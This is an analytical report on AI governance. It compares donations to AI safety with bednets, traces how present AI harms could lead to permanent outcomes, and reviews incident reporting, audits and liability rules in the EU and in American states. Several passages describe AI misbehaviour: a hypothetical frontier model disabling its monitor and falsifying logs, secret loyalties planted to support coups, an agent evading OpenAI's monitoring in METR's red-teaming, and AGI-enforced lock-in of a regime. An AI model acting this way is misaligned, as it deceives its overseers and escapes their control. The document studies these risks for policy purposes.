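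### Whether the case can guide a donor

A measure can be a good use of public money without being the best use of a donation. The American government accepts safety rules that cost millions of dollars for each life they save, so AI governance has to save lives at a lower cost than those rules do. A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, anywhere in the world, can save one for about $4,000 by buying bednets.

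The donor's standard is about 20 times higher than the government's, even though the donor counts everyone in the world and the government counted only Americans. At $4,000 per life, $1 billion of bednets saves 250,000 people. To match that, $1 billion spent on AI would have to cut the probability of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by 0.0031 percentage points. On Shulman and Thornley's harsh assumptions, the government's break-even point was 0.0015 percentage points for $10 billion, or 0.00015 for $1 billion.

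| Cut in risk from $1 billion | Source of the figure | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00015 points | Break-even for the American government | About $81,000 |
| 0.001 points | Greaves and MacAskill (1% of a 0.1% risk) | $12,500 |
| 0.0031 points | Break-even with bednets | $4,000 |
| 0.1 points | 1% of a 10% risk | $125 |

On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, saving a present life through AI safety work costs three times as much as saving one with bednets, though the same estimate made AI safety look extremely cost-effective when they counted future people. With Ord's 10% risk of AI catastrophe and the same guess about what $1 billion can do, it costs a thirtieth as much as with bednets. People who agree that only the living count can therefore disagree about where to donate.

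Several adjustments favour bednets. They mainly protect small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a global catastrophe. If the risk is spread over a century, many people alive today would die of other causes before the catastrophe came, although this matters much less if the danger is only a few years away. Donors also need to consider what an additional dollar would achieve. Even if the first billion bought a lot of safety, later donors have to fund whatever projects earlier funders left, which may be ten or a hundred times less effective.

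People in the effective altruism movement have argued about this for years. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* complained that Open Philanthropy spent a lot on projects that were arguably among the best uses of money only if longtermism was true, but granted that AI safety might also be very cost-effective just by saving current lives. Others think it misleading to recruit people by arguing that AI might kill everyone they know if the recruiters actually rank AI above malaria because they value future generations. Alexander's version of that argument gives a sound reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that a donor should choose AI safety over bednets.

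The two answers may differ because a government and a donor face different choices. A government has to protect its own citizens and has trillions of dollars to do it with, so it can fund every measure that passes the test. A donor with a fixed sum has to choose among causes. Someone who gives even a small weight to future generations would need much less evidence to choose AI. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI spending becomes a better use of money than bednets once humanity's survival is worth a little over three times as much as the lives of the people now alive, which is a much weaker claim than strong longtermism.

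A donor can also try to influence government spending. Shulman and Thornley note that almost everyone would benefit from a safer world but few gain personally from campaigning for one, and they think longtermists are well placed to do so. If public money cut the risk at Greaves and MacAskill's rate, a donor would match the cost-effectiveness of bednets by directing a little over three public dollars to reducing the risk for each dollar donated, ignoring what the government would otherwise have done with the money. Successful lobbying often moves much more than that, but lobbying can also fail completely. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president had maintained funding for asteroid defence in their 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk.

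## Whether today's AI problems have permanent effects

Unlawful surveillance is worth stopping even if nobody remembers it in fifty years. But a longtermist deciding whether to prioritize stopping it over research on superintelligence also has to ask whether the damage would still matter in the distant future. Only damage that lasts that long would give longtermists a reason to fix present problems beyond the reasons everyone else has.

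Few present problems could ruin humanity's future directly. The usual claim is that some are existential risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely or leave us less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not be an existential catastrophe itself but could push countries into using nuclear weapons or developing worse biological ones. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) apply the idea to AI systems that already exist or that developers will clearly be able to build soon.

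Dafoe's essay for the Future of Humanity Institute explains why a risk factor can deserve as much attention as the danger itself. For example, policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy. Doctors have measured how much cancer smoking causes, but only some of the links between present AI problems and permanent harm are supported by evidence, and the others are guesses.

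### Four causal chains

There is good evidence for the first step in the argument that AI surveillance could lead to permanent tyranny. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that AI surveillance was spreading faster and to more countries than experts had realised. The buyers ranged from closed autocracies to advanced democracies, and even democracies with strong courts often failed to protect people's rights. Private companies also contribute to surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention Amazon's doorbell camera company, Ring, which had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments.

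The next link is that surveillance weakens opposition. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites research that found more self-censorship in societies that had introduced AI surveillance. This is some evidence, but a correlation doesn't establish that surveillance caused the self-censorship, and a regime can still be removed even if people criticize it less. Autocrats also lose power through death, military defeat and coups, and surveillance doesn't prevent all of these. The final link, to a repressive regime that lasts indefinitely, is conjecture. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen claim only that surveillance makes such a regime possible, whatever its probability.

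In a second causal chain, social media leads to bad decisions about advanced AI. Recommendation systems choose posts that keep people on a site, which favours posts that make them angry. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, used Facebook's feed algorithm to gather like-minded users into large groups and gradually make them more receptive to false stories. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that a polarised public elects politicians who won't compromise, so legislatures struggle to pass laws against serious dangers. They also point to the COVID-19 pandemic, when vaccine conspiracy theories spread widely online just as governments needed the public's cooperation.

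It is less clear how much of this polarisation is due to AI. Dafoe says only that social media has "arguably" made political communities less able to work together. He infers that democracies that deliberate badly will be worse at shaping advanced AI, which is plausible but untested. It is also hard to say what a better-informed legislature would do, since specialists disagree about whether AI development should speed up or slow down.

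Dafoe's third chain, which he calls value erosion, starts from competition. The pressure that leads racing AI developers to cut corners on safety also pushes competitors to give up anything else that people value but that makes them less competitive. Dafoe suggests that global competition is already eroding privacy and relative equality. In the long run, the countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that survive might be those that gave up the most of what people value, and the survivors' values would then be permanent.

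The first part of this argument is ordinary economics, but the conclusion assumes that nobody stops the race, and countries sometimes do. For years they competed for multinational companies by cutting corporate tax, but in 2021 some 130 countries and jurisdictions backed a plan for a global minimum rate. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give this example and also describe how belief alone can start a race. If American officials are convinced that China is racing to dominate AI, they may cut corners to win, which gives Chinese officials a reason to do the same.

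The fourth chain leads to nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, which is why countries hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. Dafoe worries that AI could find them by analysing satellite images and data from undersea sensors. A country that expected to lose its missiles in a surprise attack would have a reason to fire them first. Autonomous weapons could also escalate a clash before humans could intervene.

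Strategists understand this logic well, but we can't tell from it whether AI has made nuclear war more likely so far. AI could also help defenders, and experts still disagree about which side it favours in cyberattacks. A nuclear war is far more likely to kill billions than to end humanity for good, so this argument adds less to the longtermist case than to the cost-benefit case.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a diagram of these connections and counted them. Tension between states contributes to five of their six sources of existential risk, while surveillance contributes to only one, the stable repressive regime. They tentatively conclude that relations between states deserve more attention, but call such comparisons speculative at best. Counting the connections ignores how strong each one is, so it would be misleading if the one from surveillance turned out to be the strongest.

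### Collapse without a decisive moment

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event in which humanity fails. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the usual picture of AI risk "decisive" because in it a superintelligence takes over and everything is lost at once. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and interact for years, until society is so fragile that a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Climate change is similar in that each emission is minor, but together they could do irreversible damage.

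Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and household devices have become tools for criminals. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

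If catastrophe happens this way, the usual division between social and existential risks is a mistake. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said that his worries differ from Timnit Gebru's because hers are not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, the harms she worries about could be early stages of the disaster he fears.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks can spread, but it isn't evidence that their effects are permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. Kasirzadeh gives the least support for the step that makes the risk existential, from a terrible decade to an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody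 has yet set the thresholds at which society would become too fragile, or validated models of how the disruptions interact, and proposes simulations and monitoring to address this.

The claim that today's AI problems could accumulate into a permanent catastrophe is more plausible if the result is a permanent regime rather than a ruined world. Survivors in a ruined world could try to rebuild, but a regime can use its power to stop anyone from replacing it.

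### How AI could make a regime last

All four chains end with something becoming permanent. Greaves and MacAskill's entrenchment scenario, for example, depends on AI removing what used to bring regimes down, such as a ruler's death or a mutiny. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could make such entrenchment feasible by preserving a detailed statement of someone's values without error and running institutions that pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

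On one definition, a feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. The feature itself may go on changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might look very different a thousand years later, but which country had won could still make a difference.

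Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, sets out how a dominant power could do this:

1. It writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it.
2. It puts that AGI in charge of the police and the army, or builds police and military robots that obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack can destroy it.
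4. It regularly reloads an original copy to check that later versions haven't drifted from the goal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means.

Two countries could enforce a permanent treaty in much the same way, if each could verify what the other's machines would do. A dictator could also live on as a digital copy. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a regime might not need surveillance, because it could design its citizens to approve of it.

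A regime doesn't need everything required for permanent rule at the start. If its leaders can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure the next forty, they may never lose it. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come before the technology for permanent rule exists, which gives present-day institutions a way to affect the distant future. For example, a surveillance network built in 2026 might keep a government in power until AGI arrives, even though the network couldn't keep it there for a million years.

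Someone first has to gain that much power. In the past, a would-be dictator needed thousands of people to follow orders, and some of them could refuse. AI systems doing the same jobs might not refuse. *Here Are The Pathways* lists several ways to use AI in a coup, drawing on 2025 work at Forethought by Tom Davidson and colleagues. A developer could give a system a secret loyalty, which is a hidden objective of helping a particular person or group. A leader could also openly demand the system's loyalty, or use better surveillance to defeat opponents. Auditors could look for secret loyalties before governments rely on a system, but the post says that little empirical work has been done on this threat. The lock-in argument therefore describes in detail what future technology might allow, but nobody has observed any of its main steps.

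### From extinction to concentrated power

Many longtermists have nevertheless moved towards this worry. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how people who a decade ago focused on events that would kill everyone now often work on extreme concentrations of power. Hutchinson asked around for the reasons and found three changes in the world.

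Three developments raise the risk that someone will use AI to seize power. First, aligning AI with human intentions looks more feasible than many people expected. Models can work out what a person wants from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave, for example by cheating to finish a task, the reason is usually easy to understand. But an AI that reliably does what it is told is also more useful to a dictator. Second, AI has advanced steadily enough for ambitious people to see the value of controlling it, but too fast for governments to prepare. Third, the American federal government has been unusually hostile to safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers.

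Hutchinson isn't sure that these reasons explain the whole shift. Concentrated power is easier than extinction to discuss with outsiders, because more of them find it plausible, so longtermists may emphasise it to keep allies. The turmoil on OpenAI's board also made the ambitions of AI companies' leaders more vivid without necessarily revealing anything new. Preventing extinction still seems to Hutchinson to be a much clearer way to affect the distant future.

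MacAskill replied that extinction is less special than it looks. If humans died out but most mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at perhaps 50%. These guesses leave about a one-in-four chance that our region would stay empty, so preventing extinction may be worth 75% less than longtermists supposed. He also expects that an AI that took control would most likely leave some humans alive, since keeping them would take almost none of its resources. Another commenter thought there were compelling arguments for the opposite.

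MacAskill thinks there is less than a 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, but more than a 50% chance that one will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. He accepts that the second figure would be lower if it covered only changes whose direction we can predict, and those are the only ones anyone can act on. In a survey he ran at a meeting on existential security in February 2026, AI-enabled concentration of human power ranked first, ahead of misaligned AI, and biological risks ranked fifth. Only 16 people answered, so the survey is mainly evidence that this view has supporters. He estimates that AI safety still gets ten to a hundred times as much money and labour as work on concentrated power.

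This shift brings longtermists closer to some critics of present-day AI on certain problems. It gives them their own reasons to care about police surveillance, weak courts and companies with too much power, but much less reason to care about a biased hiring tool, unless its effects on inequality last.

### Why the effects might not last

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad doubts that most human actions have large lasting effects. He gives three reasons why an action's long-term benefits seldom outweigh its short-term effects: the effects of most actions fade, we often can't predict whether lasting effects will be good or bad, and we may never think of the options that would help most.

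The first reason is partly about probabilities. Suppose an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation worth ten lives. The chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is then less than one in a million, and astronomical effects are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the action's expected value. Thorstad doesn't claim that every action fits this curve. The lock-in argument is, in effect, that some political choices don't, because they have a small chance of an enormous effect.

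Thorstad accepts that there are exceptions. In the 1990s the US Congress began funding the Space Guard Survey, which has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. He grants for the sake of argument that the survey's long-term benefits outweighed anything else the money could have done. A commenter in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* pointed out that his argument limits how often longtermism applies but doesn't refute it in cases like this. Surveillance reform isn't much like asteroid detection, though, because nobody can estimate how often permanent dictatorships arise the way astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth.

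Advanced AI might also outweigh the effects of whatever people achieve now. Hutchinson notes that new technologies have often upset the balance of power, and AI could bring many new technologies at once. A 2026 ban on facial recognition may matter little if, a few years later, a government has machines that can predict dissent without recognizing faces.

Whether a reform's effects last long enough to matter depends heavily on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a reform's effect disappears every ten years. An eighth of the effect would remain if the decisive period began in thirty years, and about four-fifths if it began in three. Short timelines therefore weaken the objection that social effects fade, but they also leave less time to pass a reform and make it work.

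Helping to pass a lasting policy does not necessarily have a lasting effect, because someone else might have passed it later. Vasco Grilo, replying to Hutchinson, argued that even if the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens lasts for ever, a campaigner who helped to pass it may only have brought it forward by three to ten years. The same could be true of a surveillance law. Its permanent value depends on whether the country would otherwise have missed its chance, for example because a regime had first become impossible to remove.

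The last part of the objection is that indirect work has to be much easier than direct work to be worth choosing. If a risk factor accounts for a share s of some risk, removing a fraction f of the factor removes only f × s of the risk. Suppose poor public debate accounts for a tenth of the risk from advanced AI. A billion dollars spent on improving debate would then have to remove 10% of that problem to match a billion dollars of direct work that removed 1% of the risk. Long causal chains tend to make s small. If four independent steps each happen half the time, all four happen only one time in sixteen.

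This is a strong argument against funding present-day causes in general for the sake of the distant future. It is weaker against work on concentrated power, where the present harm could lead to a permanent outcome in only a step or two. If MacAskill is right that this work gets a tenth to a hundredth of the resources of AI safety, an extra dollar may also do more good here than in AI safety. Nobody has measured how much direct work reduces the risk either, so the estimates on both sides of the comparison are guesses.

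### What evidence could settle it

Forethought cites the American constitution as an example of a lasting institutional choice, since its liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. But this example is one of the constitutions that survived, and others did not. France adopted a written constitution in 1791 and abandoned it the next year. MacAskill also mentions two English queens who tried to impose their religion by force. Mary I's restoration of Catholicism did not outlast her, while the Church of England that Elizabeth I re-established still exists. A well-informed observer in 1555 would have struggled to predict which of the two churches would last.

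A fair test would start with every constitution or surveillance law adopted in some period, including the forgotten ones, and count how many were still in force after five, fifty and a hundred years. Economists study examples of lasting historical change in a field called persistence studies, which Thorstad thinks is the right place to look. The best comparisons would be between similar countries that made different choices by a narrow margin, because these would also help answer Grilo's question of what would have happened anyway. To test the surveillance chain, researchers could check whether autocracies that bought AI surveillance lasted longer than similar ones that didn't, especially after a leader's death.

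If most reforms disappeared within five years, few of today's would last long enough to affect the arrival of advanced AI, even on short timelines. Longtermists would have a better reason to work on reforms now if they usually lasted for decades. History is a weaker guide to what happens after advanced AI arrives. MacAskill compares the past to a spinning roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball settles. Past regimes also depended on mortal rulers and human soldiers, so how they fell is little evidence about regimes that don't.

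Experiments on AI systems could help show whether permanent rule by AI is feasible. Researchers could give a model a goal, retrain it many times on other tasks, and measure whether the goal survives. They could also plant secret loyalties in some models and test whether auditors can tell which models have them. If goals drifted despite every attempt to preserve them, permanent rule would look less feasible. If goals survived and auditors kept missing the planted loyalties, the case for working on concentrated power would be much stronger.

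## Which policy measures serve both aims

A single law might reduce both present harms and the risk of a catastrophe, even if fixing today's AI problems does little for the distant future. Audits and incident reports seem useful for both aims, but checking hiring software for racial bias is quite different work from checking whether a company can control its newest model, so a legislature can fund either kind of audit without getting the other.

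Four questions help to tell whether a measure serves both aims:

1. Which AI systems does it cover?
2. What event triggers it?
3. Would someone concerned only with present harms pay for it?
4. Does it set back the other aim?

The text of a law usually shows what it covers and what triggers it. Most AI rules are either use-based, applying to what people do with a system, such as hiring, or model-based, applying to a model because of its capability, its developer or the computing power used to train it. Asking who would pay for a measure shows whether it has supporters in both camps, each with their own reasons. Setbacks also need checking, because a law can help one camp and set back the other in ways that are easy to miss.

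### Two cases under five laws

In one hypothetical case, a hiring tool is biased against one ethnic group. In another, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) misbehaves before its release, when the developer's programmers are already using it to write code. The model switches off the software that monitors it and falsifies the logs to hide this, but injures nobody.

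Companies often use a model internally before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff had for six months before the public did. A company can also keep a model to itself permanently.

The European Union's AI Act classes hiring software as high-risk, which brings duties such as ensuring data quality, keeping records and providing human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. They will apply to tools already on the market by then only if the design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a biased tool in 2026 and keep using it outside these rules, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August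 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a benefits office with a model like the Dutch one would have more than three and a half years left.

The same amendment does help in one way, by letting the makers and users of AI systems process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Employers can therefore test their hiring tools for bias now, before the high-risk duties begin.

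The frontier model is a harder case in Europe because it is unclear whether the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to a model that no customer has used. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not postpone these duties. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it covers companies that put a system into service, which on one reading includes a company that uses its own system. Pistillo calls the question open.

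California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is a clearer case. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the main duties it places on the most advanced developers. They must publish a safety framework, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state and report critical safety incidents. The framework must cover risks from a company's internal use of its models. None of these duties apply to hiring tools.

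Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised, except that Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit.

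Whether the developer has to report our misbehaving model depends on a definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
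- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The last of these does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. Our model falsified its logs outside any test, so the developer would probably have to tell the state within 72 hours. If the model had instead broken out of its test environment openly, without deceiving or injuring anyone, none of the four definitions would clearly apply. Such a case is plausible, as the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) mentions an incident in which an OpenAI model circumvented its controls and affected real infrastructure.

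Colorado took the opposite approach in 2024, passing a use-based law that required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state first postponed the law from February to June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court then blocked enforcement on 27 April. In May the legislature replaced the law with one that drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

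The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. An employer will have to tell applicants that it uses software to help decide whom to hire and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain what part the software played. Applicants can correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. A rejected applicant would learn that software had helped to reject them, but not whether it had marked down everyone from the same ethnic group, because that pattern shows up only when someone compares many applicants.

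| Law | Biased hiring tool | Frontier model misbehaving before release | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered as high-risk | Unsettled | Hiring duties postponed to 2 December 2027; duties for general-purpose models apply |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered | Starts 1 January 2027 |
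| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, human review | Not covered | Starts 1 January 2027, replacing the 2024 Act |
| Illinois's audit law | Not covered | Covered | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

None of the American laws covers both cases. The EU's Act has rules for both hiring systems and general-purpose models, but legislators postponed the hiring rules and not the others. So in December 2026 a rejected applicant has to rely on ordinary discrimination law, which already forbids what the tool does but gives the applicant little help in discovering it.

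The timetable isn't much better for people worried about catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, before Illinois's first compulsory audits begin.

### Ten measures compared

| Measure | Systems covered | Trigger | Would someone concerned only with present harms pay? | Does it set back the other aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Whichever the law names; in three states, the largest models | An event that fits the legal definition | Yes, if the definition includes everyday harms | No, unless minor reports swamp the office |
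| Outside audits | Whichever the law names | A date or a release | Yes, for systems already in use | No, though good auditors are scarce |
| Whistleblower protection | Those that protected employees work on | An employee's disclosure | Yes, if it protects staff who see everyday harms | No |
| Liability | Any system that causes a provable injury | An injury and a lawsuit | Yes | No, unless developers can trade it away |
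| Technical staff in government | Whichever the office oversees | None | Yes | No, but their time is limited |
| Bias audits | Tools that help decide about people | Use of the tool, often yearly | Yes | No |
| Training-compute thresholds | Models above a set amount of computing | Crossing the threshold | Hardly | No, if other rules cover small systems |
| Chip export controls | Hardware | A sale abroad | Hardly | Somewhat, where they reduce access to useful AI |
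| Limits on open-weight models | Models that anyone can download | Release of the weights | Partly | Yes, they hinder outside research |
| Refuges | None | A global disaster | No | Only by using up money |

### Reports, audits and whistleblowers

The same name can mean very different things in these three measures. For example, a biased hiring tool could wrongly reject a million people without causing a "critical safety incident" under New York or Illinois law. Both states define catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The model must also have done something specific, such as giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or evading its developer's control.

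That threshold isn't especially longtermist either. A global catastrophe, as Shulman and Thornley define it, kills a hundred million times as many people as the threshold requires. Someone who cares only about people alive today would want to know about a cyberattack that killed 60 hospital patients. The state laws therefore fit the cost-benefit case well, and they would suit many people focused on present harms if the list of reportable events were longer.

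A single reporting office could serve both aims if the law required reports of both everyday harms and signs of losing control of an AI system. The second category should include near misses, in which something went badly wrong but nobody got hurt. Regulators can learn about biased hiring from thousands of actual cases, but they can learn about existential catastrophe only from near misses. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

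Urgent reports could get lost in a combined system. An OECD monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news recorded about 2,700 in 2024 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Some of that growth may come from wider press coverage. Still, an office with a handful of staff would need a way to pick out a single report of a model deceiving its developer.

Audits vary even more. A typical bias audit, such as the yearly one that New York City requires for automated hiring tools, compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose it recommends 30% of white applicants for interview and 18% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.6, and American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. This ratio is easy to calculate and useful to someone concerned with present harms, but it has no bearing on whether a model would sabotage its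 monitoring.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor gets unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must assess its internal controls. The developer must then publish a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year. The law forbids payment that depends on the result, which weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it.

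A bigger limitation is that the audits check whether companies comply with their own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company could pass by faithfully running a monitoring system that doesn't work.

METR's reviews from October 2026 show what a more thorough outside reviewer can find. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR describes how two researchers tried to get past the system OpenAI used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. They found several ways an agent could avoid it. They also found that, when the testing began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to this stage.

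METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from Anthropic's own models. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It did not think the company's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment. A check of whether Anthropic had published the right documents could easily have missed this difference in reasoning.

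Someone concerned only with present harms might fund a little work like METR's, because an agent that can evade its monitors could also leak customers' data, but they would probably not make it a priority. Supporters of bias audits and supporters of METR's reviews both ask for "independent audits", so a law has to specify which systems will be audited and which test will be used before either group can tell whether it requires the audit they want.

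Whistleblower protection has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Illinois law defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who discovers that the company's recruiting software discriminates doesn't fit that definition, and an ordinary programmer who sees the frontier model switch off its monitor may not either. New York's Act has no section on whistleblowers. Protecting anyone in an AI company who reports a serious danger or a breach of the law would serve both aims and cost the state very little.

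### Liability, expertise and safeguards

Liability comes closer to having the same effect for both groups, because it applies to any system that causes harm. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use self-driving cars as an example. A manufacturer that has to pay for crashes has a reason to test its cars carefully in new surroundings, and the habit of careful testing may carry over to more dangerous systems.

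Liability works less well as the harm gets larger. Suppose a company worth $200 billion causes a disaster that costs $20 trillion. It can lose at most $200 billion, so it has a financial reason to prevent only 1% of the damage. After human extinction, no courts would exist to hold a company liable. Liability is therefore a good tool against biased software and dangerous cars, a fair one against medium-sized disasters, and almost useless against the largest ones unless the law makes companies pay before the harm occurs, for example through compulsory insurance.

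Under Colorado's new law, if someone sues over a discriminatory decision, the court divides fault between the company that made the AI tool and the company that used it. A contract between them can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The maker is liable only for uses it intended or marketed, so an employer that ranked applicants with a general chatbot, against the chatbot maker's instructions, would probably be the only one liable for the result.

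A bill's title can mislead. The title of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) differs by one word from the audit law's, but Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it to protect developers from lawsuits. As introduced, the bill would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Victims would lose a remedy and developers would lose a reason to be careful, in exchange for documents that the audit law requires anyway.

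In New York, the attorney general can instead seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. For the biggest developers it is trivial, so the law has to depend mostly on publicity and on regulators who understand what they read.

Employing technical staff in government is one of the best candidates for a measure that serves both aims. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute gives a recent example of what happens without such staff. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to Bailey, officials never formally explained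 the order, and the weakness that apparently prompted it was also present in older models that were already public. He wants more funding and expertise for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models.

People who can design a test, read a model's logs and recognise a misleading statistic are useful to both a benefits office and a national security agency. But they can only work on what their office oversees. New York is setting up an office for its frontier AI law and charging developers for its costs. Colorado budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of one post for its law on hiring, lending, insurance and several other fields. A government that put all its skilled staff in one of those offices could serve only one aim.

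An EU rule partly addresses this by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including those that deal with discrimination, request documents that a company has given to an AI regulator. The regulator must obtain missing documents for them where necessary. An equality body could then use a file collected for safety reasons to investigate biased hiring.

Some measures have the same effect under different names. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the maker has not taken reasonable precautions. These can include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse, and they must account for attempts to get around them.

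People concerned with present harms wanted this ban for reasons unrelated to bioweapons, but it also improves protection against some catastrophic misuse. A developer that learns to make refusals hard to bypass is working on the same technical problem as one that wants to stop its model from helping terrorists. The ban does not address the risk of a model that pursues its own aims.

### Measures that mostly serve one aim

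A training-compute threshold determines which models a law covers. The three state laws set it at 10²⁶ operations, and New York and Illinois explicitly count later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The main advantage is that a developer can estimate the number before training starts, so the state can identify which models to watch before an accident happens. The threshold also spares small companies. It does almost nothing about present harms, because a discriminatory hiring tool may need far less computing than the threshold.

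Thresholds also lose accuracy over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall outside the law. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability and sets no computing threshold. A definition based on capability is more accurate in principle but harder to enforce, because somebody has to measure the capability first.

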